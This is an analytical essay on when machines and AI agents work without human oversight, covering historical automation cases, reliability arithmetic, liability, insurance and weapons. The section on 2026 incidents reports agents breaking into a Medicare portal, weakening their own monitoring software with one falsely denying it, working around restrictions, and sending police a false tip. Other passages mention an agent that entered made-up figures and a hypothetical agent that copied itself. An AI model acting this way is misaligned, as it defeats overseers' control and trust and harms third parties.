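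A limit of $9,000 reduces that expected loss to about 0.025, even though it isn't the best limit for either version of the AI. If the AI has the small bias, the limit slightly increases the owner's loss, from 0.0004 to 0.0007. So an owner who doesn't know how well aligned her AI is has more reason to limit it, and the limit doesn't have to be precise. But she does need to know in what way the AI might go wrong, because a limit on spending won't stop it from buying misleading advertisements.

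The standard case also leaves out disasters, since an agent with a bias of 0.1 never overspends by more than $1,000. Real losses can be far larger. At that bias, delegation's advantage over advice is about 0.021 per decision. If the AI also overspent by about $144,000 once in every 10,000 decisions, that advantage would disappear. The $9,000 limit would prevent that mistake, but a spending limit can't cap some other harms, such as a leak of customers' data.

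Copies of an AI also share their mistakes. If a hundred shops each have a human manager whose budget is typically off by $1,000 in either direction, most of the errors cancel out, and the combined budget is typically off by about $10,000. If all hundred use the same AI and it errs by $1,000 in the same direction everywhere, the combined budget is off by $100,000. A shared bias is therefore a greater risk to an industry or a government than the calculation for any single shop suggests.

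Shared errors also make it less useful to ask a second adviser. Wolitzky shows that two biased advisers can together reveal the whole truth if the decision-maker responds to any disagreement in a way they both dislike, because neither then gains by lying alone. But two copies of one AI may give the same wrong answer, leaving the owner with no disagreement to respond to. She would learn more by asking an AI that another developer had trained on different data.

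## Which industries kept a human operator, and why?

Several industries have already had to choose whether to let a machine decide. Lifts, stock exchanges and many new metro lines now run without a human operator. Airliners still carry two pilots, and radiologists still read mammograms. Driverless taxis and container ports are somewhere in between.

### Lifts and trading floors

By 1900 manufacturers were selling lifts that passengers could work by pressing a button. Large buildings kept their operators for another half-century, partly because somebody had to coordinate several lifts during the morning rush. In 1950 the manufacturer Otis installed a system that did this automatically in a Dallas office building. Many passengers still disliked riding without an operator, so manufacturers added emergency telephones and recorded voices. A strike in 1945 had also given New York landlords a reason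 to switch, because it left office workers unable to get to the upper floors. The economist James Bessen compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found that automation had eliminated only one of them, the lift operator.

Stock exchanges took about 30 years to move from human to electronic trading. Toronto introduced electronic trading in 1977, but in 2005 people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled most trading in the shares listed there. American rules helped protect them by requiring other markets to respect a better price quoted in New York, even if a person there needed many seconds to respond. In 2007 a new rule took effect that protected only prices a computer could accept immediately. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator, the average time to execute a small order in New York fell from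 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed shares fell from 79% to 25%, as business moved to electronic rivals.

At that speed nobody can check each order, and errors can be expensive. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program, which sent out millions of unintended orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made it worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

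The regulator fined Knight $12 million because its controls were inadequate. For example, the firm had no automatic limit on its total exposure. The regulator didn't require a return to having people approve orders.

### Driverless metros

The first driverless metro opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Railway Technology. By the end of 2018 there were 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, with 1,026 km of track. In its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), UITP, the international association of public transport, projected that this length would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan. It reached only 1,686 km that year, about 9% of the world's metro length, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. By 2026 the total had passed 2,300 km, including about 1,000 km in China, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential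 of Automated Metro*, a study by RATP Dev, which runs such lines. The study describes driverless trains as increasingly the standard choice for new lines.

*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) found that running trains without staff on board could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%, based on data from 23 lines. The best lines ran up to 42 trains an hour. But these lines cost more to build, and only two metros had estimated the return on that investment, at 10% to 15% a year.

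Much of the extra money goes into simplifying the machine's environment. Platform-edge doors keep people off the track, and cameras, radar and other sensors can detect them where there are no doors. Removing the driver also forces operators to maintain trains better. A driver can often keep a train with a minor fault in service, while an automated line has to withdraw it (UITP, 2021).

Safety doesn't seem to have held driverless metros back. Railway Technology wrote in about 2018 that they had enviable safety records and that no city had gone back to drivers after automating a line. In January 2022, a passenger in Shanghai died after being trapped by a platform door and hit by a driverless train. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) leaves open whether the cause was a malfunction or an operating error. People also die on lines with drivers,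 so one death can't show whether driverless lines are safer.

Most metros still have drivers more than 40 years after Kobe, partly because most lines are old, and converting one means replacing signals and trains and altering platforms while passengers are still using them. Union opposition is another reason. In London, trains on the Victoria, Central and Jubilee lines drive themselves between stations, and Railway Technology's *London Underground* describes drivers there as needing only to open and close the doors. When Boris Johnson, then mayor, wanted to remove drivers, the union leader Bob Crow called it "a lethal gamble with passenger safety".

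Some metros have also kept staff on trains that could run without them. Community of Metros, a group that compares metro systems, found that some lines keep an attendant on every train for reasons such as customer service. These lines save less on wages, but passengers have someone to ask for help.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airliners have already lost most of their cockpit crew. In the 1950s a long-haul cockpit could hold a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment replaced the radio operator and the navigator. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that new airliners could also fly safely without the flight engineer, whose job the pilots' union had fought to keep. Airliners first landed automatically with passengers on board in 1965.

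The planemakers Airbus and Dassault have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. In February 2023 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, ruled out single-pilot airliners by 2030, but said it might allow this arrangement as early as 2027 (Reuters, *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*). In January 2025 it postponed that decision to 2030 (Goytia 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

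A study for EASA then asked whether solo cruising could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on a survey, interviews, earlier research and experiments in Airbus simulators. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety, for these reasons among others:

- **A pilot who falls ill.** In an earlier simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice. Sensors that track eyes or heart rate are less accurate, and may miss the odd remark or pale skin that would alert a colleague.
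- **Waking up.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after they wake, and they judge their own recovery badly. Pilots in the simulator found it hard to stay out of decisions while they recovered.
- **Cross-checking.** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The mistake lasted until the second pilot came back and they went through the decision together.
- **Toilet breaks.** The solo period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

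This doesn't prove that solo cruising is dangerous. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a solo period had just been cut short, though few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire started. The manufacturers also withheld details of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't judge how well the systems would work. But a regulator that insists on equal safety can refuse to allow solo cruising until someone proves it is as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

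Using fewer pilots might not save airlines money either. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that crews can rest in turn, and manufacturers want to reduce that number. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training without being able to fly longer with fewer people.

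EASA planned to test advanced "smart cockpit" systems with two pilots on board first, which would have produced the missing evidence. This is a sensible way to introduce any automation, because people can compare the machine's judgment with their own before relying on it. But EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the related rulemaking as on hold. The agency's first proposed rules for AI, from November 2025, cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

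In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio (2026), *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski (2026), *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

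Unions oppose smaller crews. In 2024 unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers voted to resist them, and in December 2026 their federation joined the pilots' campaign. "One pilot means no backup," said Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have an interest in keeping the jobs, but the EASA study largely supports their point about backup.

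### Fewer readers for each mammogram

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Ten years later, radiologists still read scans, but they may soon read far fewer in breast screening.

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists look at each mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that system or to one in which AI sorted the images by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the images, two read those with the highest scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group did not have more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common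 in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

Interim results had shown that the AI system reduced readings by 44%, from 200 per 100 women with two readers to about 112. It removed most of the second readings, much as solo cruising would remove the second pilot for part of a flight, but in this case a large trial showed that the smaller team did at least as well.

Hospitals have good evidence for dropping one of the two readers, but this trial doesn't show that they can drop both, because it never tested AI alone. It also can't show what the last reader adds. That reader might catch the AI's mistakes, or might overrule the AI when it was right, as people did with the fake hotel reviews.

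Medicine does allow AI to work without a doctor on some narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. No specialist has to interpret the images. The system decides only whether there is damage, and if it finds any, it refers the patient to a specialist, who takes over the case.

### Taxis and ports

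Driverless taxis work in a far less controlled environment than metros, so their operators keep people available to help. For example, if a Waymo car can't determine whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers, but the car still decides how to drive. The person advises and the machine acts, which reverses the usual arrangement between a person and a tool.

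The savings depend on how often the cars need help. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant could in theory serve 33 cars, but only if no two of them needed help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that assistants fell behind, and some cars stopped and blocked streets. Hundreds of stopped cars can get in the way of ambulances, even though stopping is usually safe for a single car.

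Stopping an autonomous car can also be complicated. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later ended Cruise's robotaxi business.

Container ports look much easier to automate. They are fenced off, the containers come in standard sizes, and a crane can stop without danger. Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes in 1993. But after a strike in 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract that bars fully automated terminals until 2030 and ties new machinery to job guarantees.

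Ports have kept people because of productivity as well as bargaining power. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that automated ports had lower running costs but were 7% to 15% less productive than conventional ones. The automation the union blocked may therefore have been less profitable than either side has implied.

### Why the posts lasted

| Post | Environment | If the machine fails | Who resisted | What the person costs |
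|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | Closed shaft | It stops and passengers wait | Unions, nervous passengers | Much of the running cost |
| Floor trader | Electronic market with fixed rules | Trading can stop, but losses grow within seconds | Exchange members, helped by old rules | Seconds of delay per order |
| Metro driver | Tunnels, often with platform doors | The train stops | Unions | Much of the payroll |
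| Second pilot | Open sky, changing weather | The aircraft can't stop in the air | Unions and regulators | Little compared with fuel and aircraft |
| Second mammogram reader | Standard images | A cancer may go unnoticed for months | Doctors and regulators | About half the reading work |
| Taxi driver | Open streets | The car can usually stop | Local regulators, drivers | The largest part of most fares |
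| Port machine operator | Fenced terminal | The crane stops and ships wait | Unions | A large part of running costs |

Whether a machine can run without a human operator seems to depend most on whether it can stop safely. An airliner can't do so in mid-flight, so passengers would be in serious danger if the only pilot fell ill and the automation failed. Machines in more closed environments need help less often, which is why driverless taxis still need remote assistants and lifts don't. Liability explains less, because in most of these cases the company running the machine pays for its failures whether or not a person is at the controls.

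Even where a machine could do the job and stop safely, people often kept their posts for decades because of other factors. Lift operators remained for half a century after push buttons were introduced, though they were still useful in busy buildings for most of that time. New York's floor traders were still working 30 years after Toronto began trading by computer, then lost most of their business within a few years of a rule change. Metro drivers keep their jobs largely because old lines are expensive to rebuild, and American dockworkers because of a contract. The second airline pilot is a different case, because nobody has yet shown that an airliner would be as safe with only one.

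### What this predicts for office work

Most office work has few of the protections that kept these people in their jobs. A company can install an AI agent without construction work. In most office jobs, no regulator demands proof that an agent is as safe as an employee, and few office workers have a union as strong as the dockworkers'. An agent that processes invoices can also stop at a doubtful one and leave it for a person. The New York exchange is probably the best guide to how quickly such work can change once no rule protects it, and human approval of routine actions may disappear within years rather than decades.

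Human operators will probably last longest where the law requires a named professional, as in company audits, or where mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse. Elsewhere, many may end up like Waymo's assistants, answering questions from dozens of agents. Their employers will need to budget for enough spare staff to cover days when all the agents get stuck at once, a cost that is easy to overlook.

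The comparison is weak, though, because lifts and metros do one fixed job in surroundings that engineers made predictable, while much office work is closer to driving in a city. AI also improves far faster than lifts did, so an agent may soon take over the remote assistant's job as well, and human posts would then disappear faster than these cases suggest.

Failures in an office can also be much harder to notice. People in a stuck lift know it has stopped, but the agent that couldn't read the scanned bills entered made-up numbers and carried on. The ability to stop safely doesn't help if neither the agent nor a person detects the failure, so office agents may need human checks that a machine as simple as a lift does not.

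## Do reliability, liability and insurance favour bounded systems?

Before a company takes people out of a process, it needs to know how often its agent will make a serious mistake and how much of the damage the company will pay for. An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail at most long jobs.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects any, its chance of finishing the job is

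0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish nine jobs in ten, it could afford a mistake in only about one step in 950.

Agents do correct themselves, though. A coding agent runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. If it repairs half of its mistakes in time, it finishes 61% of these jobs, and if it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 90%. But it has to notice the mistake first, and the agent that made up numbers for the scanned bills had no failed test to reveal the error. An agent also can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

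Limiting how much work an unreliable agent does between tests can make it faster. For example, a job might have 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of failure. If software tests the work only at the end, and the agent starts again after each failure, it needs about 273 steps on average. If software tests the work after every ten steps, and the agent repeats only the failed block, it needs about 111. This requires good tests and steps that the agent can repeat safely, but no human approval.

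In practice, models' mistakes aren't independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

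Even so, the models did much better than they would have if their mistakes were independent. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on single tries would give it a 70% chance of 16 right answers in a row, but it scored 92.4%. Opus 5.5 scored 63%, compared with a predicted 23%. As in METR's repeated runs, a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. This helps bounded systems, since a company can find out which kinds of work an AI always gets wrong and avoid using it for them. However, Kelly and colleagues attribute only about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails, and the rest to questions it sometimes gets right, which are harder to find in advance.

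The error rates themselves don't carry over to office work. The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, most wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models worked without tools.

### The incidents of 2026

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The government learned of it only in September, and Kobie (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported that OpenAI then described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them, and that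 one of the agents falsely denied it.

Anthropic, a leading developer of agents, disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one of Anthropic's models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it made its own agents more bounded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

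Some evidence suggests that buyers did the same. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results of a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The Medicare breach can't explain the fall, because it became public a month later. A drop of 19 points in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

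Banks are a clearer example. In October JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited the risk of "rogue agents" (Hong 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The German bank Scalable Capital had admitted AI assistants in August, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A bounded system can therefore reach customers whom an unrestricted agent can't. Many customers evidently want such agents anyway, since CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have found them operating in accounts.

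Surveys suggest that trouble with agents is common but disagree about how common. Mascellino (2026) reports one survey in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) describes a poll of 685 chief information officers, in which 31% worldwide had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. That poll's question is narrower, which may explain the lower figure. The software company Dataiku paid for the poll.

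Few companies seem to have given up agents because of this. *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026) reports that Cisco, Intuit, Workday and ServiceNow are adding layers of oversight, and *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) describes firms that limit what agents may do.

### When autonomy pays

A deployer that drops a human check saves money on every task and accepts a slightly higher risk of an accident. Let S be the saving per task, q the added probability of an accident, L the loss it causes, and s the share of that loss that the deployer bears. Autonomy pays when

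S > q × L × s

Suppose an agent saves its deployer $20 per task but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500,000 accident. The added risk costs $50 per task on average, so the deployer profits from autonomy only if it bears less than 40% of the loss. A deployer that bears 25% gains an average of $7.50 per task, while everyone else together loses $37.50. If a better agent reduced the added risk to less than 1 in 25,000, the deployer would profit even if it bore the whole loss.

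American courts use a similar calculation to decide whether someone was negligent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. In the example, the company skipped a $20 precaution against a $50 risk, so it would owe the full $500,000 if the accident happened. If this rule worked perfectly, companies would use autonomous agents only where the savings exceeded the harm. But victims have to find out that an agent harmed them, then sue and prove it. If only 30% of them succeed, the company's expected liability falls to $15, and skipping the $20 check saves it money again.

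### Who pays in Europe

The European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), count software as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own name, must compensate anyone a defect injures, even if it took reasonable care, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. Victims normally have to prove the defect, but if the technology makes that too difficult, they need only show that a defect is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

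The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim under it. It therefore gives the maker of a surgical robot a strong reason to limit the robot's autonomy, but gives the seller of a bookkeeping agent almost no reason to limit the agent's. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's coverage with JPMorgan's warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

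European law may also be more lenient towards tools than agents. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat a chatbot's wrong answer as bad information or as faulty software, but the maker of an agent that gives a patient the wrong dose could hardly argue that the agent only provided information.

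The directive might also exclude an agent that escapes from a test, because a company isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes responsibility for harm during testing as part of a wider debate about liability. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new ones, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

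Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to let people understand, override and stop them. This requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lawmakers postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already on sale by those dates have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, so companies have a reason to start selling their agents before then.

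Even then, Article 14 won't generally require a person to approve each action. The oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, and a person who watches and can press a stop button may be enough. Article 14 also won't apply to most ordinary office work, such as writing code or sending sales emails.

### American courts and states

The United States has no comparable federal law, so much depends on courts and individual states. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. Deployers can therefore expect to bear a larger share of the loss, although the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

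Some state laws go further and require AI to be used only as a tool in certain decisions. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or another qualified professional decide whether to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, though AI can help with the decision.

Tools can also lead to lawsuits. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening software had unfairly rejected him for jobs at many employers. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue, reasoning that discrimination law would lose much of its force if it treated software differently from a human decision-maker. A system that only recommends candidates can therefore create liability for its maker, at least if employers follow its recommendations.

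A human supervisor can reduce the damages a system's maker pays. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman while its driver was reaching for his phone, a Florida jury in 2025 put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. A maker that keeps a person nominally in charge may therefore have less reason to make its machine safe than the operator of a driverless taxi, which has no driver to share the blame.

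### Insurers and public buyers

Many business insurance policies were written before agents existed and don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers evidence about AI risks, so it would benefit from their concern.

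An insurance exclusion increases the share of a loss that the deployer bears, which should make autonomy less attractive. But it favours tools only if it distinguishes them from agents. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording and notes that AI now drafts marketing material and screens job applicants. If a policy excludes everything that arises out of AI, a company loses cover for losses from a chatbot's draft as well as from an agent's payment, so choosing the chatbot gives it no insurance advantage.

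AI poses a particular risk to insurers because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and can plan for it. If one faulty model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Limiting what each firm's agent can lose to $10,000 would cap the payout in that year at $100 million. Insurers should therefore offer much better terms for bounded systems if they can verify the limits.

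Some start-ups are trying to insure AI agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, which has raised $10 million to monitor every agent that a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. That sum is small next to the losses Harbor might face, and it is too early to know whether such policies will make bounded agents noticeably cheaper to run. Cyber insurers are changing their policies too. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack. An agent that leaks data using a password its owner gave it may not fit that definition.

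Governments can also require limits when they buy AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, including tests before use, human oversight and a way to appeal, though officials can grant waivers. European public bodies can add model clauses on oversight and record-keeping to their contracts with suppliers of high-risk systems, but the clauses are voluntary. High-risk systems for public authorities that were on sale before the AI Act's new rules began must comply by August 2, 2030. These terms favour systems that people can supervise, but they don't rule out agents.

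### Records and responsibility

All these rules depend on someone finding out what the AI did. Software is in principle easier to audit than an employee because it can record every action, but few companies track their agents this thoroughly. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports a survey by Salt Security, a security company that sells products for this problem. Only 12.5% of respondents fully tracked their agents' actions, and 17.5% could stop an agent automatically.

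Under the EU's product liability directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, unless the company can prove otherwise. This favours bounded systems with short, readable records. Even with a complete record of what an agent did, nobody may be able to explain why it did it, especially if it worked with hundreds of other agents.

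*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an AI to speed up a home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to owning the one that approved the connection.

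One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable people own. Its agents would need a digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money, and the certificate would link those actions to the owners. The company would also hold money and computing power that it could lose in court, so AIs that wanted to keep these resources would have a reason to obey the law. Liability would then make autonomy workable instead of limiting it. But an agent doesn't need a certificate to break into a website, and the plan would give AIs control over property. A service could identify who is responsible more simply by admitting only registered agents and limiting them to fixed tasks, as Scalable Capital does with trades.

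### Why the pressure may be too weak

A company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the accident in the example is a hundred times rarer but a hundred times worse, with a 1 in a million chance of a $50 million loss. The added risk still costs $50 per task on average. But a start-up with $2 million in assets can lose only 4% of the damages, or $2 per task on average, so it will take the $20 saving. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge for the whole risk, but only if some insurer were willing to cover it, and nobody could pay for the largest disasters.

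Fines have similar limits. Knight Capital's fine was tiny compared with its trading losses. The case also casts doubt on the liability condition, because the firm bore those losses and still hadn't limited its exposure. Companies sometimes misjudge rare risks even when they will pay for the losses.

The easiest way to satisfy a rule requiring human oversight may be to hire someone to approve a system's decisions without checking them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Each rejection was officially a doctor's decision. Human review often fails even when reviewers take their time, so such a rule could add the cost of a reviewer without making anyone safer.

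The reviewer may even protect the company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But courts can disregard a reviewer whose role is only nominal. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides whether to lend.

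### When the machine is safer

The liability condition can also favour autonomy. If removing the person makes accidents less likely, q is negative, and the deployer saves on both wages and damages. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, but insurance claims are harder to interpret generously than a company's own safety ratings. An insurer relying on these figures would charge more to cover a car with a human driver.

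Waymo's cars are still bounded, since they carry passengers only in areas the company has approved. Liability here favours removing the driver but keeping the limits. It could also favour replacing a clerk with an agent that makes fewer mistakes when entering invoices, if a spending limit caps the losses from the mistakes that remain.

A company might eventually be negligent for keeping a person in charge. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios for weather forecasts. Most tugs had none at the time, but the court decided the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them. A hospital that refuses to use a safer machine could one day face the same argument.

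## Does war push weapons toward autonomy?

Courts and insurers have much less influence on a battlefield, where keeping a person in charge can mean losing a ship or a battle. Some attacks come too fast for a person to respond, jamming can cut a weapon off from its operator, and an army can buy drones faster than it can train pilots. These pressures favour autonomous weapons, usually defined as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human help. But each pressure affects a different part of the job.

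### Too fast for a person

A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is roughly 20 km away. It then reaches the ship in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 20 seconds at 1,000 metres a second.

The crew has even less time to decide, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose the ship has to stop the missile at least 5 km away, and its interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second, so it takes 5 seconds to get there. The slower missile reaches that point 50 seconds after it appears, which leaves the crew 45 seconds to decide. The faster one reaches it in 15 seconds, which leaves them 10. An officer who takes half a minute to approve a shot could stop only the slower missile.

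Navies have used automatic modes against incoming missiles since around 1980, when the American Phalanx gun entered service. Phalanx finds the missiles with its own radar and, in automatic mode, fires without human approval. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, lets the crew either approve each shot or have the system fire at anything that meets conditions they have set. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

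These are bounded systems with a human on the loop. The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can switch it off, and the Phalanx can only hit things that come close to the ship.

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a good decision at this speed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

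The Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system, caused similar accidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile, the battery received no identification signal from it, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane. On April 2 Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

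The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny error rate was likely to cause friendly-fire deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control.

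### Cut off from the pilot

Much of the fighting in Ukraine depends on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and are steered by a pilot watching live video. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of such systems. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most crash or drift off course.

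A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone receives. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong. Vehicles often carry their own jammers, so the pilot tends to lose contact just before the drone hits. Trees and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends.

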